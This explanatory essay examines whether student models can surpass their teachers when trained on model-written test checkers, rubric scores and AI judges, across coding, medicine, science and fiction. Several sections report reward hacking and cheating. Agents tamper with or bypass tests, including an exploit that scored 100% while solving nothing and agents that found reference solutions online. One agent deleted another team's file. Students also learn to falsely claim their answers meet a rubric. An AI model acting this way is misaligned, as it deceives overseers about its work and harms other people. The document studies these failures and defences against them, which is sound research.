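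Poor code quality is a different problem, because it can go undetected even when the tests are correct. Suppose 8 of a student's 16 attempts pass, and 4 of those 8 are well written. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, all 8 have an advantage of +1. The student learns to prefer patches that pass, but the reward doesn't distinguish the well-written ones from the rest. If hasty patches pass more often, training will favour them.

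### Checkers written by models

Most everyday programming tasks lack suitable tests, so somebody has to write them before a student can train on the tasks with RLVR. Veritas is a system that has a model write the tests. A coding agent receives the task and the initial state of the files or database, but no correct solution or previous attempts. It writes a program that will pass or fail later attempts.

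Zhang and colleagues give the agent three kinds of help:

- **A list of the evidence the checker will have.** An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so, so the checker has to trust the database over the conversation.
- **A library of rules that tasks often leave unstated.** An airline's baggage allowance is one example. The agent uses the library only when the checker will be able to read a record of the attempt.
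- **Nine principles for writing checkers.** One is that a correct solution must pass even if it looks different from the expected one.

One of their cases shows how a model can write a useful checker without knowing the answer to the original task. The task was to write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals, but the only data came from an undamaged plate. A checker written without the extra help could test only whether the program returned a point on the plate, so it accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre. The Veritas checker simulated damage at three points it selected and required the program to find each one to within 3 cm. It rejected the placeholder and accepted the correct solution.

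Zhang and colleagues compared the generated checkers' verdicts with those of the official ones, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If half the solutions are correct and a checker accepts half, a κ of 0.72 means the checker agrees with the official verdict 86% of the time. The researchers counted a missing verdict as wrong. GLM-5.2 wrote all the checkers in this table.

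| Benchmark | Kind of task | Best of seven ordinary coding agents | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench | Work on the command line | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science | Scientific computing | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Veritas's lead is small. Two runs of the same setup on τ²-bench differed by as much as 0.08, and with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own coding agent wrote better checkers than Veritas on all three benchmarks with usable results. The checkers' mistakes are more informative. On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas checkers rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of incomplete or corrupted solutions, but accepted only 45% of the official reference solutions.

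Official checkers more often made the opposite mistake and accepted faulty work. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with hand-written checks, the researchers could delete a whole block of changes from the correct patch and still get full marks on 36 of the 106 usable tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark, one checker gave full marks to an answer that assigned every transaction in a database to "unknown customer". AI agents largely carried out an audit of that benchmark, and 158 suspected faults remained after review. Of these, 91 made a checker too lenient and 29 too strict.

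This isn't a direct comparison on identical tasks. Zhang and colleagues removed known errors from the official verdicts before scoring the generated checkers. They note that if an official checker is still too lenient, a generated one that is rightly stricter will count as wrong. But that leniency can't explain why the generated checkers rejected so many reference solutions.

The strict checkers might do less harm in training than we would expect from their κ. Each task has its own checker, so if one rejects the reference solution, it may well reject most other correct solutions too. The student would learn little from that task but could still learn from the others. A strict checker becomes dangerous if it requires a wrong answer. On one Terminal-Bench task, two other agents guessed at the exact answer when they wrote their checkers, which then rejected the reference solution. A student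 that made the same wrong guess would be rewarded for it, and a student is more likely to make the same guess if a closely related model wrote the checker. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested generated checkers inside a training loop, so we don't yet know whether higher agreement produces better students.

### Cheating on the tests

A student can also pass by interfering with the tests. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The official checkers ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its patch could modify, and accepted the output. Hiding the tests helps but doesn't prevent every form of cheating. In several runs of METR's 2025 study, the agent couldn't see the tests but found the human solution on GitHub. METR excluded those runs.

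Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, covering programming and other ordinary agent tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a file that another team was still using.

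Even a low rate of cheating can spoil training on hard tasks. The table shows what share of rewarded attempts would be cheats at two of Gray Swan's rates if a checker accepted every honest solution and every cheat.

| Honest success rate | Cheating in 0.8% of attempts | Cheating in 8.0% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 14% |
| 10% | 7% | 44% |
| 1% | 44% | 89% |

These figures are illustrative, since Gray Swan tests finished models and a student may cheat at a different rate on a task it can't solve. But cheating earns a larger share of the reward as honest success becomes rarer. Each update then makes cheating more common, which limits how far a student can improve on its own. Running the tests on a separate machine would stop the student from tampering with them, but not from exploiting gaps in what they check.

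### How far a student could pass its teacher

A student model should be able to surpass its teacher at passing tests if the tests are reliable and the student can't tamper with them. Nemotron-Cascade's low score on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence against this, because the model learned software repair from a judge's opinion rather than from tests. Training on tests would be slow, though, because each attempt involves a large existing program.

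Automated checkers can assess some aspects of code quality. Of the 15 patches METR reviewed in 2025, 11 had formatting or type errors, which a program can usually detect. It is harder to check whether code is needlessly complicated or difficult to maintain. A developer could train a reward model on maintainers' past decisions. Those decisions come from people, so the teacher's taste would not limit the student. But the signal would be noisy, since the maintainers in METR's 2026 study rejected about a third of the patches that their projects had merged. A student could plausibly surpass its teacher on code quality too, though probably by less than on tests, and a higher score from the reward model would not be enough to prove that it had.

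Choosing what to build is much harder to learn this way. In SWE-bench and both METR studies, a person had already decided that a bug was worth fixing or a feature worth adding. It may take months to see whether that was a good decision, when users adopt the feature or ignore it, and the result also depends on marketing, competitors and luck. A company also can't release 16 versions of a product to the same customers and compare the results, as it could with 16 patches that a student writes for the same bug in an afternoon. The student can imitate its teacher's choices or learn from records of past projects, but there is no quick way to check when its own choice would have been better.

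## Medical and science answers graded by rubric

The results of medical advice also arrive late and are hard to interpret, since a patient may get worse after following good advice or recover after ignoring it. A developer can't wait for these results during training, but it can check whether an answer includes what a doctor would want. A rubric replaces the open question of whether an answer is good with many small questions that a judge can answer yes or no.

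HealthBench is the best-known medical example. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations about health, with about 48,000 criteria in all. Some criteria carry negative weights, so an answer can lose points for a harmful or misleading statement.

Suppose someone asks what to do about a blister from new shoes. This invented rubric compares two answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
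|---|---|---|---|
| Says to leave the blister unbroken | 5 | Yes | No |
| Says to cover it with a plaster or dressing | 4 | Yes | No |
| Names signs of infection that need a doctor | 5 | No | Yes |
| Says to avoid the shoes until the skin heals | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that people with diabetes should have it checked | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends antibiotics with no sign of infection | −3 | Yes | No |

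score = sum of the weights of all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive weights

The positive weights add up to 20. Answer A scores (5 + 4 + 3 + 3 − 3) ÷ 20, or 0.60, and answer B scores 11 ÷ 20, or 0.55. The judge only has to check whether each statement is present, but somebody chose the weights. If another doctor gave the signs of infection a weight of 10, A would score 0.48 and B 0.64, putting B ahead even though every yes and no in the table stayed the same.

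### Training on rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such scores as a reward for reinforcement learning in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers from existing datasets. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones. Each model received the question and the reference answer, listed the criteria (7.5 per question on average), and labelled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. No physician wrote or reviewed criteria for this dataset, so any expert knowledge had to come from the reference answers or from the models that wrote the rubrics.

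The student, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning the rubric into a reward:

- **Explicit:** the judge decides on each criterion separately, and a program adds up the weights (1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall) and divides by their total.
- **Implicit:** the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

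The implicit method did better overall. This doesn't quite fit the idea of a rubric as a set of small checks, because the judge again gives an overall rating, though now using a checklist.

Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA. Both figures compare the student with the same model trained another way, with the same judge rating its answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. A relative gain of 31% would raise a score of 20 to about 26. Gunjal and colleagues give no HealthBench scores for GPT-4o or o3-mini, the models that wrote the rubrics, so their experiment can't show whether the student surpassed them.

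A smaller experiment helps separate the value of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The student models trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and were tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Overall rating | 23.9 |
| Overall rating by a judge that sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
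| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9 |

A reference answer or a rubric alone raised the score by about eight points, and using both raised it by about twelve. The ability of the model that wrote the rubrics mattered less. Without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2, those from o3-mini to 32.4, and those from a small Qwen model to about the same, 31.9.

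Rubrics can also repeat mistakes from their source. One published science question asks how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. Its rubric gives a weight of 4 to explaining what immulcifiers do. Even if a judge applied that criterion perfectly, a student that pointed out the error might lose the points.

### Students that outscored their rubric writers

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *RubricHub*. They had several leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, write criteria for about 110,000 questions, then merged the lists. They made the rubrics harder by having a model compare two of the best available answers and add criteria for whatever made them exceptional. Medical questions ended up with more than 30 criteria on average.

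The student, Qwen3-14B-Base, was first trained to imitate answers from several models that had scored well on the rubrics, then trained by reinforcement learning with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. ResearchQA, in the table, is a set of open-ended research questions with rubrics.

| Test | What decides the score | Student | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Rubric | 69.3 | 67.2 | 49.3 |
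| ResearchQA | Rubric | 86.2 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
| GPQA | Answer key | 58.5 | 85.7 | 90.8 |

The student beat Gemini 3 Pro, a model that wrote its rubrics, by 20 points on HealthBench. Its two-point lead over GPT-5 is weaker evidence that it surpassed a teacher, because the GPT-5 figure comes from published results and the rubric writer was the newer GPT-5.1. The student also had a separate round of reinforcement learning for each domain, so the table compares specialised versions of it with general-purpose models.

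This is nearly the opposite of what the usual explanation predicts. The student is ahead on answers graded by a judge but far behind on questions with an answer key. Part of the reason is that GPQA requires a lot of knowledge, which probably held Nemotron-Cascade back too. Listing 30 things that an answer should mention is also easier than mentioning them all unprompted. GPT-5 and Gemini may know everything on the list and still write a shorter answer.

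The content of the rubrics made a large difference. When Li and colleagues kept the questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* but replaced the rubrics with their own, the student's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. In another comparison, replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with GPT-OSS-120B raised the score from 60.3 to 66.2.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to train a smaller student from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. Only the teacher was shown the rubric. Imitation alone was again not enough to match the teacher, and the student's score levelled off well below it. Reinforcement learning on the rubric score then raised a 7-billion-parameter student's HealthBench score from 0.582 to 0.673. The student matched GPT-5 on ResearchQA with answers of similar length, and it scored higher than GPT-5 on science questions from RubricHub, though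 its answers there were longer.

### Help from outside

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) set out to show in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that a student can also improve without a stronger model. They used a frozen copy of the untrained student as the judge. For each question, the student writes eight answers, and the judge compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. An answer's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. Training starts with a single criterion and adds another every 50 steps. The newest criterion always has half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest, so the student has less time to learn how to exploit any one of them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI also trained its model Kimi K2 partly on the model's own verdicts.

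On HealthBench this improved Qwen3-4B by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the Rubrics as Rewards method and 13.5% for training on HealthBench's own question-specific rubrics. On a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had validated, the gains were 25.4%, 7.5% and 10.5% respectively. Comparing answers in pairs contributed little here. When the judge scored each answer separately but criteria were still introduced one by one, the gain on the full benchmark was 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues think this is because medical criteria, such as whether an answer lists all side effects of a suggested treatment, are fairly easy to check.

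It is fair to claim that the method needs no stronger teacher, but it still used outside judgment. Motwani and colleagues built its 13 general criteria from HealthBench's rubrics, so the student learned from a summary of what physicians had written for the same benchmark. The student also had no separate teacher, so it could surpass only its own earlier version.

Another approach keeps the reference answer but drops the rubric. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a 7-billion-parameter verifier to judge whether a free-form answer agrees with a reference. The reward is a probability rather than a strict 1 or 0. A student of the same size outperformed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by 8.6%. This extends RLVR to answers that a simple matching program would misjudge, but each question still needs a good reference answer.

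| Method | Criteria | Reference answers | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o and o3-mini, for each question | Existing datasets | GPT-4o-mini |
| Li and colleagues | Several leading models, for each question | Answers written by models | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Motwani and colleagues | 13 general criteria drawn from HealthBench | None | The student before training |
| Su and colleagues | Agreement with the reference | Experts, web users or other models | A trained 7B verifier |

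### When the judge is wrong

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a student gains from its judge's mistakes. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen student with two different judges. Every 25 steps, they used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check whether the student deserved credit on the criteria for which it had just begun to receive it.

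With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, all three models rejected 39% of the new credits on medical questions early in training and 65% later. The student's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and HealthBench kept improving. *Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so some of the reward in that experiment probably came from similar mistakes. Its students still improved on a separate multiple-choice test.

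Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, only implied what was required, or covered a related topic instead of the right one. In the blister example, a judge might credit an answer that says to "watch for infection" with naming the signs of infection, though it names none.

Students can also learn to claim success. Wang, Shi and colleagues compared their method with a more ordinary one, in which the student first imitated answers from a teacher that had seen the rubric. During reinforcement learning, this student increasingly described its answers as complete and correct. One of its responses to a physics question stated that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria, and it received full marks. A response from their own method, which actually set out the equations, received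 0.648. When they told the judge to give no credit for such claims alone, the ordinary method's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while their method's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

### Which weaknesses a student finds

In ordinary training it is hard to tell when reward hacking begins, because nobody knows the true quality of the answers or all of the judge's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known biases to the reward. One judge scored answers by rubric, and another gave a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as a blessing or self-praise. The student received only the total, but the researchers recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when gains in the total began to come from the bonus.

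They tested four biases on both HealthBench and an instruction-following dataset. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio below compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both.

| Bonus for (HealthBench) | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Final HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
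| Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| No bonus | – | – | 47.4 |

Hacking began earlier when the feature already appeared in good answers about as often as in bad ones, and the three hacked runs on the other dataset followed the same order. This is probably because rewarding good answers also makes their features more common. Self-praise took longest to emerge but did the most damage, leaving the student below its starting score of 42.8.

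To detect hacking, Wang, Hao and colleagues gave an AI agent the training logs with the bonus hidden. The agent compared early answers with late ones, looked for features that had become more common, and narrowed down when the change began. It found hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting point was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Each run had a single planted bias, which is easier to detect than the mixture of biases in an ordinary judge.

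Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked whether a developer could predict the first weakness before training. They multiplied how often the student produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it:

exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × share of those accepted

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 40% of the time earns about four rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns fewer than one. The student should exploit the more common pattern first, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the rarer one.

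That prediction held in all 12 main runs in which the student exploited the judge. The pattern the judge accepted most often was first in only six of them. All 12 runs used hard questions, where a successful trick may earn the only reward in its group. The more accurate of two related judges was also easier to exploit, as Huang and colleagues had found.

The experiment used a small model and mathematics questions with reference answers rather than rubrics. Most of the patterns were too rare to matter until Lyu and colleagues added them to the student's training data. Exposure also predicts only the first trick, and in several runs another trick that the judge accepted more often later replaced it. A developer could still apply the same calculation to a rubric judge by sampling the student's answers and checking where they already receive credit they don't deserve.

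Developers can also make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training.

### Choosing what counts

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical student model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the same model before training. The three leading models preferred the trained student's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

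A probable cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and only 8.6% to errors and other things it should avoid. The blister rubric similarly gives 20 of its 23 points to inclusion. Rubric writers can easily list useful facts and warnings, but not every way an answer might mislead. During training, the answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

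These rubrics came from RubricHub, the collection used to train the student that outscored GPT-5. Mahmoud and colleagues studied a different student and did not compare the higher-scoring one with GPT-5, so that student's answers may still be better than GPT-5's. HealthBench alone can't show whether they are, because 76% of its weight also rewards inclusion. This may be why Gunjal and colleagues found that leaving out the pitfall criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score. Removing the importance labels didn't lower the score either (38.8 without them, 37.2 with them), so the exact weights may matter less than the choice of criteria.

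Models can check fairly well whether an answer names the signs of infection, which is a question of fact. On single criteria, each of the three leading models agreed with human experts about as closely as experts agree with one another. It takes judgment to decide whether every answer about a blister should include those signs and whether they are worth another paragraph. A student trained on its teacher's rubrics can become better than the teacher at covering what the teacher considers important, but the rubric score does not reward it for including anything the teacher left out of the rubrics.

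A fairer comparison would have physicians read answers from both models without a rubric and without knowing which model wrote each one. Some would probably prefer short answers and others thorough ones, and checking more facts would not settle that disagreement.

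## Fiction and open-ended writing

In July 2025 Kimi K2, an open model from the follower lab Moonshot AI, ranked first on Lech Mazur's short-story benchmark, above OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus. It also led EQ-Bench's creative-writing test, according to thezvi's blog post *Kimi K2*. The usual explanation would not have predicted these results, because K2 was not the strongest model overall and a short story has no answer key.

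According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, each model on the leaderboard wrote 500 stories of 400 to 500 words, each including ten assigned elements, such as an object, a setting and a motivation. Seven language models graded every story from 0 to 10 on 16 questions about character, plot, originality and use of the elements. SourcePulse's *writing by lechmazur* lists GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the graders in a 2025 version. If these graders favored their own companies' models, that would have helped o3 and Claude Opus, so such a bias probably doesn't explain K2's lead.

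The graders were still models, though, and the stories were very short. In a summary that thezvi quotes, Mazur praises K2's metaphors and structure but complains of ornate language, overly neat endings and characters who exist to serve the theme. He calls the stories "elegant rather than unforgettable". Human votes were favourable but less specific. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that the model came fifth overall after more than 3,000 votes on LMArena, where people choose between two anonymous answers to their own prompts.

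K2 also isn't a clear case of a student passing its teacher. The Kimi Team says the responses for K2's supervised training came from Moonshot's own earlier and specialised models. Moonshot has faced allegations that it distilled Claude, but by the company's account, K2 overtook the leading models without learning from them directly.

The lead didn't last. By April 2026 Mazur had switched to a new method, in which models compare two stories written to the same brief. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top six of 23 places. K2's successor, Kimi K2.5, was eighth, just ahead of two Chinese GLM models. It still ranked above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was fifteenth, while DeepSeek-V3.2 was nineteenth. The new method may explain part of the change.

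### How Kimi K2 learned from its own verdicts

Moonshot trained K2 with RLVR on mathematics, code and other checkable tasks. For writing and open-ended questions, it used K2 as its own judge. The Kimi Team first taught the model to judge by training it on collections of human and other preferences. During reinforcement learning, K2 wrote several responses to each prompt, and a critic, also K2, compared them in pairs and ranked them. The critic used three kinds of rubric:

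- **Core rubrics** reward clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery.
- **Prescriptive rubrics** guard against reward hacking. An answer must not begin by praising the user or explain why it is a good answer.
- **Rubrics for particular kinds of instruction** came from Moonshot's data team, which has not published them.

Moonshot also kept updating the critic with the results of K2's attempts at tasks with a checker, so that the critic's standards would keep up with the model it was judging. The Kimi Team claims that this made the critic better at judging writing too.

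For creative writing, Moonshot also sampled at a high temperature early in training and lowered the temperature later. The high temperature made the early responses more varied, so the critic had real differences to judge.

K2's advantage was fairly specific to writing. On Arena-Hard 2.0, which uses a model as judge, K2 scored 85.0 in creative writing, compared with 68.5 for Claude Opus 4. On the benchmark's hard prompts, K2 scored 54.5 and Opus 4 scored 59.7. Both models answered without extended reasoning.

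The published rubrics probably don't explain this advantage, because none of them mentions plot, character or imagery. One rewards brevity and cutting unnecessary detail, an odd target for fiction. The unpublished rubrics, the preference data or the pre-training may have mattered more. Thezvi quotes a user who noticed that K2 used specific names and places where other models stayed vague. He also suspects that K2 seemed fresh partly because readers had tired of the habits that American models share. Moonshot has not published an experiment that separates these explanations.

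### Small models trained to write

Smaller experiments make it easier to see what a judge adds. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Chinese greetings for festivals and personal occasions, such as buying a new car. Writing greetings is a much narrower task than writing stories, but the team checked the judge's verdicts against human judgments.

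A language model judge, guided by written principles, gave a reward of 1 or 0. To improve the judge's instructions, Wei and colleagues had one model write poor greetings that were hard to recognise as poor and another try to detect them. When the detector made a mistake, a third model suggested changes. They tested the resulting judge on 1,000 greetings that had been popular online and 1,000 that had not. It accepted 97.7% of the popular ones, and its reported precision implies that it also accepted about 27% of the others. If popularity is a fair label for quality, the judge's Youden's J is about 0.71.

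Trained evaluators then rated the finished models' greetings on language, creativity, emotion, cultural fit and content. The table shows the percentage of greetings that the judge and the evaluators considered good enough.

| Model | Festival greetings, judge | Festival greetings, people | Other greetings, judge | Other greetings, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B before training | 56.0 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 53.8 |
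| Imitation only | 92.6 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with the judge only | 96.6 | 95.0 | 93.4 | 92.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.2 | 93.0 | 83.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o | 46.8 | 50.0 | 45.6 | 50.4 |

The small model was trained using a judge without an answer key, and people agreed with the judge that the model was ahead of two much larger ones. It led DeepSeek-V3 by only two points on festival greetings, but by a more convincing margin of nearly seven on other greetings. GPT-4o scored below the untrained Qwen model, which suggests that the test depends heavily on local convention. The evaluators were interns and employees, and pass marks are a poor measure of which of two good greetings is better.

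Adding imitation before reinforcement learning lowered the human ratings slightly, to 93.0 and 90.2. The untrained model already wrote acceptable greetings more than half the time, so the judge had plenty of successes to reward from the start.

#### POLARIS

Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, tried something closer to ordinary fiction. They trained the student, Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,388 published stories of up to 4,000 words by 431 authors. For each story, Google's Gemini 3 Flash inferred a prompt that might have produced it and wrote a plan-like reasoning trace. Gemini also served as the judge during training, so it was the student's teacher in several ways.

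The judge scored each story with a rubric called Story Quality. A story can earn up to 100 points for six strengths, including character and narrative arc, and lose up to 151 for ten faults, such as generic language and predictable plots. The rubric also includes small open-ended bonuses and penalties. The researchers added a penalty for overwrought language after models trained to maximise the strengths wrote purple prose.

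For each prompt, the student wrote five stories, and the researchers added the human story to the group. As training continues, the student's stories tend to get similar scores, which leaves the student little to learn from, and the human story gives it a better example. The researchers calculated the human story's advantage as in RLVR, except that they took the average and standard deviation only from the student's stories and multiplied the result by a weight that rose from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. If the student's stories average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the human story scores 0.8, its advantage at full weight is 0.4 × 3, or 1.2.

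Most of the improvement came from the judge. The untrained student scored 18.5 on Story Quality, reinforcement learning without human stories raised that to 49.7, and including them raised it to 52.1. The last difference is small enough to be chance, since each kind of training was run only once. The human stories seemed to help more when the prompt asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, where the score rose from 37.7 to 44.1. A student trained only to imitate the human stories did far worse, scoring −60.6.

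The next table compares the trained student with its teacher. The LongBench-Write score combines a text's quality with how closely it matches the requested length. The Elo ratings come from pairwise comparisons on prompts not used in training.

| Test | Judge | Student before | Student after | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story Quality | GPT-5.4 | 18.5 | 52.1 | 48.5 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | GPT-5.4 | 59.2 | 70.3 | 75.0 |
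| WritingBench, literature and arts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| LongBench-Write | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.1 | 81.2 | 80.3 |
| Elo rating | Gemini 3 Flash | 1086 | 1419 | 1335 |

The student outscored its teacher on the rubric it was trained on. It also scored slightly higher on LongBench-Write, but only because its texts were closer to the requested length. On quality, it scored 90.2 against the teacher's 96.8. It scored lower on the other two rubric tests. The best evidence in its favour is the Elo rating, because Gemini 3 Flash rated the student's stories higher than its own. That rules out simple self-preference, but Gemini 3 Flash had also just provided the student's rewards for 160 training steps.

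### How writing rewards fail

A reward model trained on people's choices can predict which stories they prefer better than a general-purpose frontier model can. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit. On new pairs, these models picked the story people preferred 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose judge tested.

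*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) used a LitBench reward model to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,414 story prompts. The reward rose throughout the 200 steps, but the student's score on EQ-Bench's creative-writing test peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8.

Their remedy was to keep adding penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent stories, looked for recurring faults in the ones that the reward model favoured, and wrote at most one new penalty. A smaller judge then checked every story for the faults on the list:

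reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed faults in the story

If the student stopped making a mistake, its penalty was dropped from the list. These are some of the faults that the method found in the stories:

| Step | Fault | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dialogue that only sounds deep | Characters exchange dramatic lines that contradict each other or go in circles |
| 25 | Padding | Extra scenes and epilogues take the story well past 2,000 words |
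| 40 | Cosmic stakes | In one story, a sheep prevents the destruction of a continent |
| 55 | Lectures as dialogue | Characters explain abstract ideas in long paragraphs |
| 95 | Instant conversion | An opponent gives up a lifelong view after one short speech |
| 135 | Convenient vindication | The hero's harmful act turns out to have saved many lives |

Three separate penalties for padding were needed in the first 45 training steps: one for added scenes, one for repeated confrontations, and one for endings that went on too long. With the penalties, the student's EQ-Bench score peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.5, although its reward-model score was lower than without them.

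Some of these faults might not bother someone who reads only one story. For example, by the end of training without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model and Mazur's original leaderboard both scored each story separately, so neither could detect this repetition. During training, the share of the student's private reasoning traces that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, also rose from 1% to 59%, which suggests that the student was increasingly writing for that forum's readers.

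Better training data for the reward model may not be enough to prevent this. In a parallel experiment on counselling, Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs illustrating the faults they had identified, but the student then found mostly different ones. They measured progress with benchmarks rather than human readers, so even the evidence that the penalties helped depends on a model's judgments.

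### The judge's taste and the reader's

If the same model judges stories in both training and testing, a student can outscore its teacher without writing stories that people like better. Suppose the judge gives half a point too much to any story with an elaborate metaphor in the first line. If the student learns to begin that way and the teacher doesn't, the student will score half a point higher on otherwise equally good stories. Using a different judge for the test removes this advantage only if that judge doesn't share the bias.

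POLARIS offers a rare chance to compare a judge with readers. Two people, who did not know which model had written each text, rated texts from the student, the untrained Qwen3.5-9B and the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The judge's Elo ratings can be converted into the share of comparisons that the student should win:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating difference ÷ 400))

| Trained student against | Expected from Gemini 3 Flash's ratings | Human readers |
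|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 87% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 51.2% |

The readers agreed that training had improved the student, but they saw a smaller improvement than the judge did. They saw no clear difference between the student and the larger model. Both of the judge's figures are outside the 95% intervals for the human results (55% to 80% and 41% to 61%). The comparison isn't exact, because the readers and the judge used different prompts, and some of the readers' texts weren't fiction. The two readers agreed with each other only moderately. They liked the student's voice and its commitment to the prompt, but they complained of jargon, contradictory details and, despite the penalty for it, overwrought prose.

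Readers confirmed that the student improved, but not that it surpassed its teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, because Rajendhran and colleagues did not ask them to compare the two.

Changing the judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. GPT-5.4 gave its own stories an average Story Quality score of 72.4, compared with 68.7 for the published human stories. That could be self-preference, but Gemini 3 Flash also rated GPT-5.4's stories above the human ones. Either GPT-5.4 writes better than the anthologised authors, at least by this rubric, or models from different companies give higher scores to some of the same qualities in writing.

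Expert readers have rated models' fiction less favourably. When 60 language models and 60 people wrote five-sentence stories from the same cue words, models and non-expert readers both rated the models' stories as more creative. Expert ratings, however, generally agreed with automatic measures that found the models' stories less novel, surprising and varied than those of average human writers. In an earlier test, experts were three to ten times less likely to pass a model's story than a professional author's. Frontier models have improved a great deal since these studies, but the results show that ordinary readers and model judges can agree with each other and still disagree with experts.

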